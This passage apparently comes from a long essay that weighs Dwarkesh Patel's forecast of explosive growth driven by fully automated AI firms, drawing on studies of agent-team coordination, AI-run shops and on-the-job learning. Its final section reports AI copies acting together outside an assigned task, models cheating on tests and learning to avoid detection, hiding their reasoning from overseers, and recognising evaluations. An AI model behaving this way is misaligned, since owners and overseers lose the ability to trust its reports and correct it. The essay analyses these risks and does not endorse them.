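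Besiroglu supported the forecast with an estimate of how soon a chip would pay for itself. An Nvidia H100 does roughly 10^15 operations a second, which is also a common, though uncertain, estimate for the human brain. If the chip could run software as good as the brain's, it could earn a human wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year. It costs about $30,000, so it would pay for itself in four to seven months. Allowing some margin, Besiroglu estimated that the economy would double around once a year.

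The calculation leaves out the electricity, building and networking equipment that the chip needs, and the robot or laboratory that many jobs need as well. If matching a brain took ten chips, the payback time would be three to six years. The first million AI workers might earn $50,000 each, but a billion of them would compete with one another and push the wage down. A chip's earnings can buy another chip only if factories can make one, which depends on a supply chain that Erdil himself said would be very hard to double. But 30% growth requires a doubling time of 2.6 years rather than one, so the forecast can hold even after some of these corrections.

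By August 2026, Patel was citing work by the researcher Damon Binder. Binder used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to ask how quickly a fully automated economy could double its entire stock of goods and equipment. This is a better basis than the price of one chip because it includes the factories and materials that the chip calculation leaves out. Patel thought it very likely that the world economy would eventually double every year, though not within five years.

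### Bottlenecks and regulation

Tyler Cowen objects, as Patel put it to his guests, that the slowest sectors would hold back the rest. When one sector becomes much more productive, its products get cheaper and take up less of people's spending, so the sectors that haven't improved come to make up most of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

Erdil and Besiroglu accept the effect but say that critics can't use it to rule out 30% growth without quantifying it. A critic would have to identify the tasks AI can't do, estimate their share of the economy and how poorly other goods substitute for them, and account for workers who move from automated jobs into the remaining ones.

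As a rough example, suppose AI can't do 10% of today's work, nothing can substitute for that work, and everyone whose work is automated retrains to do it. Output could then rise tenfold before that work became the limit, enough for almost nine years of growth at 30%. If AI can't do half of today's work, output could only double, and 30% growth would last less than three years. Explosive growth could therefore happen for a while despite bottlenecks, but they could still end it unless AI can eventually do the remaining work too.

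In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) examines that last case, assuming that compute can do all economically valuable work. He concludes that the economy would automate every task essential to growth. Output would then rise in proportion to compute and labour, with most of the increase coming from compute, and the growth rate would depend on how quickly people and machines could build more computing capacity. This is more modest than Erdil and Besiroglu's suggestion that doubling a firm's compute could more than double its output.

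Restrepo also doubts that everything would be automated. In a passage that Fortune (2026) quotes, he suggests that much of the work people do now may not be essential to growth and "may never be automated". Compute might go to more important problems instead. If so, fully automated firms could drive growth while many people kept working in ordinary ones.

Regulation is the objection that Erdil takes most seriously. Countries have strong economic and military reasons to use AI, and those that restrict it would fall behind. But the world has managed to avoid human cloning, and Erdil thought it reasonable to give a 10% to 20% chance that global regulation would slow AI enough to prevent explosive growth. In August 2026, Dylan Patel predicted more resistance, with governments blocking data centres and restricting models, especially once AI's demand for capital raised interest rates for everyone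 else.

### Who would buy the output

One of the readers who asked about customers on the Dwarkesh Podcast site pointed out that when Google replaces an engineer, the rest of the economy loses a source of demand. Google would indirectly hurt itself, because it depends on advertising by companies that need customers.

In the April interview, Besiroglu argued that people would want that much more. Average world output is around $10,000 per person a year, he said, while some people happily consume millions, and new kinds of products would appear, as they did in the Industrial Revolution. His argument about what people would want is convincing, but the readers were asking how people would pay for it.

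When wages disappear, the money from sales goes to the owners of firms, chips and land, who can spend it or invest it in more factories. An automated economy could therefore have plenty of demand, but much of it might be for data centres and robots instead of groceries and cars. Besiroglu noted that many Americans own homes or have retirement savings, which he expects to rise greatly in value. People with neither would depend on wages, and in Restrepo's model labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Some of Patel's readers expected a universal basic income to become politically feasible for this reason.

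How much most people have to spend would affect how large firms become. In the model by Imas and colleagues, a firm needs a very large market to become a giant. If most people had little to spend, the largest market might be for the equipment that AI firms buy from one another, and the first giants would be more likely to appear there than in consumer goods.

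## Whether copies of an AI model coordinate and share one aim

Patel's forecast of very large firms depends on copies coordinating far better than people do. The agent teams that researchers have measured mostly send each other text instead of internal states, so the results are only indirect evidence about the copies Patel describes.

### How much each extra copy adds

In *Swarm Scaling*, published in September 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much a group of agents gains as it grows. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that ten agents do about as well as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. In general, N agents do as well as one agent with N^λ times the tokens, and Ord puts λ between 0.48 and 0.68. Doubling the number of copies is therefore equivalent to giving one agent 1.4 to 1.6 times as many tokens.

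The main benefit is speed. To match a single agent, a group needs

time = 1/N^λ of the single agent's time

total tokens = N^(1 − λ) times the single agent's tokens

With four agents and a λ of 0.5, the job takes half as long and costs twice as much, which is close to what Ord found for a four-agent swarm.

Economists call a similar shortfall among people working on the same problem "stepping on toes". Ord found that the effect is about as large in swarms as in human teams. That is respectable for a new technology, but Patel's argument depends on copies doing much better than people. Imas and colleagues use a formula for the best size of a firm, and a coordination score in Ord's range would put that size at only about two to four copies, although their measure of coordination isn't quite the same as Ord's.

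### Work that divides and work that doesn't

An average exponent hides large differences between tasks. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team the agents worked separately and somebody combined their output. In the others they talked to each other, reported to a coordinating agent, or did both. Each team had to share roughly the amount of compute that the single agent had to itself. The changes in success rate, relative to the single agent, were:

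| Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | −70% | −39% |

In financial analysis, agents could research different aspects of a company at the same time, while a single agent followed one lead at a time. The steps in the *Minecraft* tasks had to happen in order. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did anything useful.

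Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to stop improving results once a single agent could complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This seems to weaken Patel's argument, since he assumes very capable workers. But the study tested 2025 models on short tasks with fixed budgets, and its statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results. An AI firm would presumably use large teams only for projects that no single agent could finish in time. Cemri and colleagues listed 14 ways in which agent teams fail, but they did so in early 2025, using even older models.

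Some of the limits would remain even if the agents communicated perfectly. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports that when agents receive their tasks in advance, their gains generally follow the laws that describe networks of computers. The best known of these is Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, N workers can speed it up by at most

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

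If a twentieth of a project has to be done sequentially, a million copies can finish it at most 20 times as fast as one copy could. While a company waits for a building permit or a clinical trial, it gains nothing from having workers who understand each other perfectly.

Copies also have trouble coordinating when nobody divides the work for them. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) put teams of identical models into ALEM, a simulated world where they had to work out how to cooperate. On the hard setting, the teams averaged 6.2% of the available score, while a human tester reached 22.1% after 455 of the 10,000 steps. Some models made progress on the basic tasks but coordinated poorly, and others did the reverse, which fits the distinction Imas and colleagues draw between competence and coordination. However, the models had no practice at this kind of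 teamwork, and a company would have good reason to train its AI workers for it.

### What copies lose by talking

Patel treats communication as something a firm can hardly have too much of. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, found a case where it does harm. They had up to 30 agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They then estimated how many independent opinions the group was worth:

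effective size = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ measures how closely the agents' answers agree. A group of 30 agents counts as 30 if they answer independently (ρ = 0) and as one if they all give the same answer (ρ = 1).

After debating, 30 copies of a small Qwen model were worth about 1.2 agents on hard multiple-choice questions. On difficult arithmetic they were worth about 1.8, compared with about six for copies that revised their answers without seeing the others'. Revision raised accuracy from 10% to between 26% and 28%, but copies that reread their own answers gained about as much as those that read other copies' answers.

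The experiment used mostly small models and didn't let the agents divide up the work, so it can't show how well copies would build a product together. Its findings do matter when mega-Sundar asks its copies for advice. The firm would do better to collect the copies' answers before letting them talk to each other, and better still to ask some different models, given what Yang and colleagues found about variety.

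### Where large teams have succeeded

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. The agents used 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. In *Noam Brown*, Patel (2026) asked Brown, an OpenAI researcher, what the result implied about large teams. Patel compared the effort to one person thinking full-time for 4,000 years, and was surprised that running so many agents in parallel hadn't cost more.

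In the Chinese transcript *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (程, 2026), Brown says that he wouldn't attribute even 10% of the achievement to multi-agent coordination, and that the main reason for it was a very strong general model. He is judging one result, and OpenAI hasn't tried the problem with a single agent, but his view is nearly the opposite of Patel's thesis that people overrate the intelligence of individual models.

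The saving in time may still have been enormous. If Ord's exponents held for 10,000 agents, a single agent would have needed between ten months and five years. That is a long extrapolation, because OpenAI's published tests stop at about 16 agents. Brown described the speed-up in those tests as slightly less than proportional, but in his own example four agents finished only twice as fast, half the proportional gain. He expects web research to divide among agents very well, mathematics fairly well and novel-writing badly.

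The way these agents organise themselves fits Patel's argument better. OpenAI gives them little more than a tool for sending messages to one another. Brown recalled two agents that had reached different answers. They explained their reasoning, found the mistake, and one of them told the rest of the group that it had changed its answer. *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说：1 万个 Agent 解出世界级难题，多 Agent 贡献不到 10%* (林, 2026) contains another transcript, in which Patel observes that the agents formed hierarchies with something like middle managers. Brown replied that the arrangement emerged by itself, although OpenAI had given the agents some guidance and they had learned about organisations from human writing. Replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies might therefore not get rid of middle management.

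Ethan Mollick, who teaches management, expected people to spend years working out how to organise agents. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) concedes he was wrong and calls organising work "just one more thing AI can learn to do".

Two other mathematical projects used far fewer agents. Axiom Math described in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* how dozens of agents converted the roughly 15,000-page human proof of the classification of finite simple groups into a form that a computer can check. The agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Anthropic reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that dozens of agents produced a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

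These projects suited agent teams unusually well. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents had existing proofs to follow. A long proof breaks into statements that different agents can work on separately, and a proof checker rejects any faulty piece. Axiom's staff directed one project, and a single researcher directed the other. Under these conditions, agents that misunderstand each other can still succeed because the checker catches the resulting errors, but a company deciding whether to buy eBay has no comparable check.

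Software lies in between, since a program that compiles and passes its tests may still be badly designed. Cursor, a coding tool company, found that errors accumulate when large groups of agents work for a long time. Some files kept growing, so the company let agents flag them, blocked further changes and had another agent split them up. Agents also tended to avoid changing core code even when it needed changing. Cursor now lets an agent deliberately break that code and leave a comment explaining why. Other agents run into the resulting errors, read the comment and update their own parts. This works well, but it is far from the perfect communication that Patel expects.

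### AI-run shops

Running a shop is a harder test for an AI model than proving a theorem, because customers can argue with the model. In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money in the first trial, partly because Anthropic staff talked the model into giving discounts.

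For a later trial that year, Anthropic used newer models and added an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were Claude models, and a manager that is lenient in the same way as its employee is a poor check on it. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the trial is weak evidence of how well an AI could run a shop now. The problem with the manager is more likely to persist, because Patel wants copies of one model at every level of the firm.

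On 29 September 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, agents that work around the clock, including Specialist Dots for particular roles in a company. OpenAI hopes teams of Dots will eventually work together for a customer, but for now buying a Dot is more like hiring an assistant than founding an automated firm.

### Learning on the job

Merging requires a model to learn from its work. In June 2025, in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel argued that language models couldn't do this the way people can. He compared using them to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next one written notes. No set of notes, he argued, would produce a good player. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied that he was less sceptical about many of Patel's points.

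Patel also thought that once the problem was solved, a model whose copies learned every job in the economy and pooled what they learned might become superintelligent without any further advance in algorithms. Much of what he had written about mega-Sundar five months earlier therefore depends on models being able to learn on the job.

By late 2026, agents could keep a good deal from one task to the next. Cursor's comments pass a lesson from one agent to many others. In an advertisement accompanying the Brown interview, Patel says that Grok Bot, which helps make his videos, has learned his team's preferences and no longer needs to be told them each time. An advertisement is weak evidence, and two months later he complained that GPT-6 couldn't be his video editor. Both statements can be true, because a bot can remember that a client likes short captions and still lack an editor's sense of when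 to cut.

Notes like these correspond to the written summaries in Patel's account of merging, and they leave out much of the tacit knowledge he wants the firm to keep. A reliable way to put each day's lessons into the weights would bring the firm he describes much closer to reality.

### Whether the workers want what the owners want

Patel's claim that the principal-agent problem disappears inside an AI firm covers two separate problems, bad motives and bad judgement. In the April 2025 interview, Erdil put more weight on incentives, while Patel put more on the limited bandwidth of the person in charge. A firm can increase AI Sundar's bandwidth by buying more chips, but this won't give AI Sundar the right aims.

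Copying removes some familiar conflicts. An AI engineer doesn't need to exaggerate its results to win a promotion or hide a mistake to keep its job. But copies with the same weights can still work against each other if they have different instructions. Suppose one must cut data-centre costs and another must launch a product quickly. Each will see the evidence that comes up in its own job and may honestly conclude that the other is hurting the company. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that agents' pictures of their surroundings overlapped by only 34% after ten interactions. Copies in such a dispute would need someone to settle it, as human departments do.

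The larger difficulty is deciding what the shared aim should be. Hadfield and Koh compare giving an AI a goal to writing an incomplete contract. No contract can cover every situation, so people fill the gaps with law, custom and their sense of what the other side meant. A company that trains its AI managers to raise profits may not have told them whether they can neglect repairs that will matter in five years. Human managers also exploit such gaps, but some will object to an unclear instruction, whereas identical copies may all choose the same wrong reading.

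Copies that agree with one another may therefore still disagree with their owners. In a July 2026 evaluation, many copies of an AI model acted together outside their assigned task. Brown blamed the model's training, not the teamwork. OpenAI had deliberately trained its agents to cooperate with one another, but a model pursues whatever its training rewards, and a badly chosen reward produces behaviour that nobody intended. On this account, good teamwork makes a mistaken aim more dangerous. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, similarly argue that making each model well behaved isn't enough once agents collaborate.

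Erdil's proposal to train the right preferences into workers has the same problem. Brown pointed out that if a model cheats on a test during training and nobody notices, the training rewards it for cheating, so it can learn to avoid detection as well as to do the job. Developers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but penalizing what they find may teach the model to hide its reasoning too.

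Patel makes an exception for shareholders in a footnote, and it is a large one. They would know mainly what the AIs running the firm reported. If the internal auditors were copies of the managers, they might share the managers' aims and blind spots. Hiring auditors that use a different company's model should give shareholders more independent evidence, but those auditors would need access to the data and weights that Patel regards as the essence of the firm.

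Before giving AI Sundar the job, its owners could put copies of it through thousands of invented crises to see whether it ever misled them, which no board can do with a human chief executive. The test would be much less useful if AI Sundar could tell that the crises were invented, and Brown warns that models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them.
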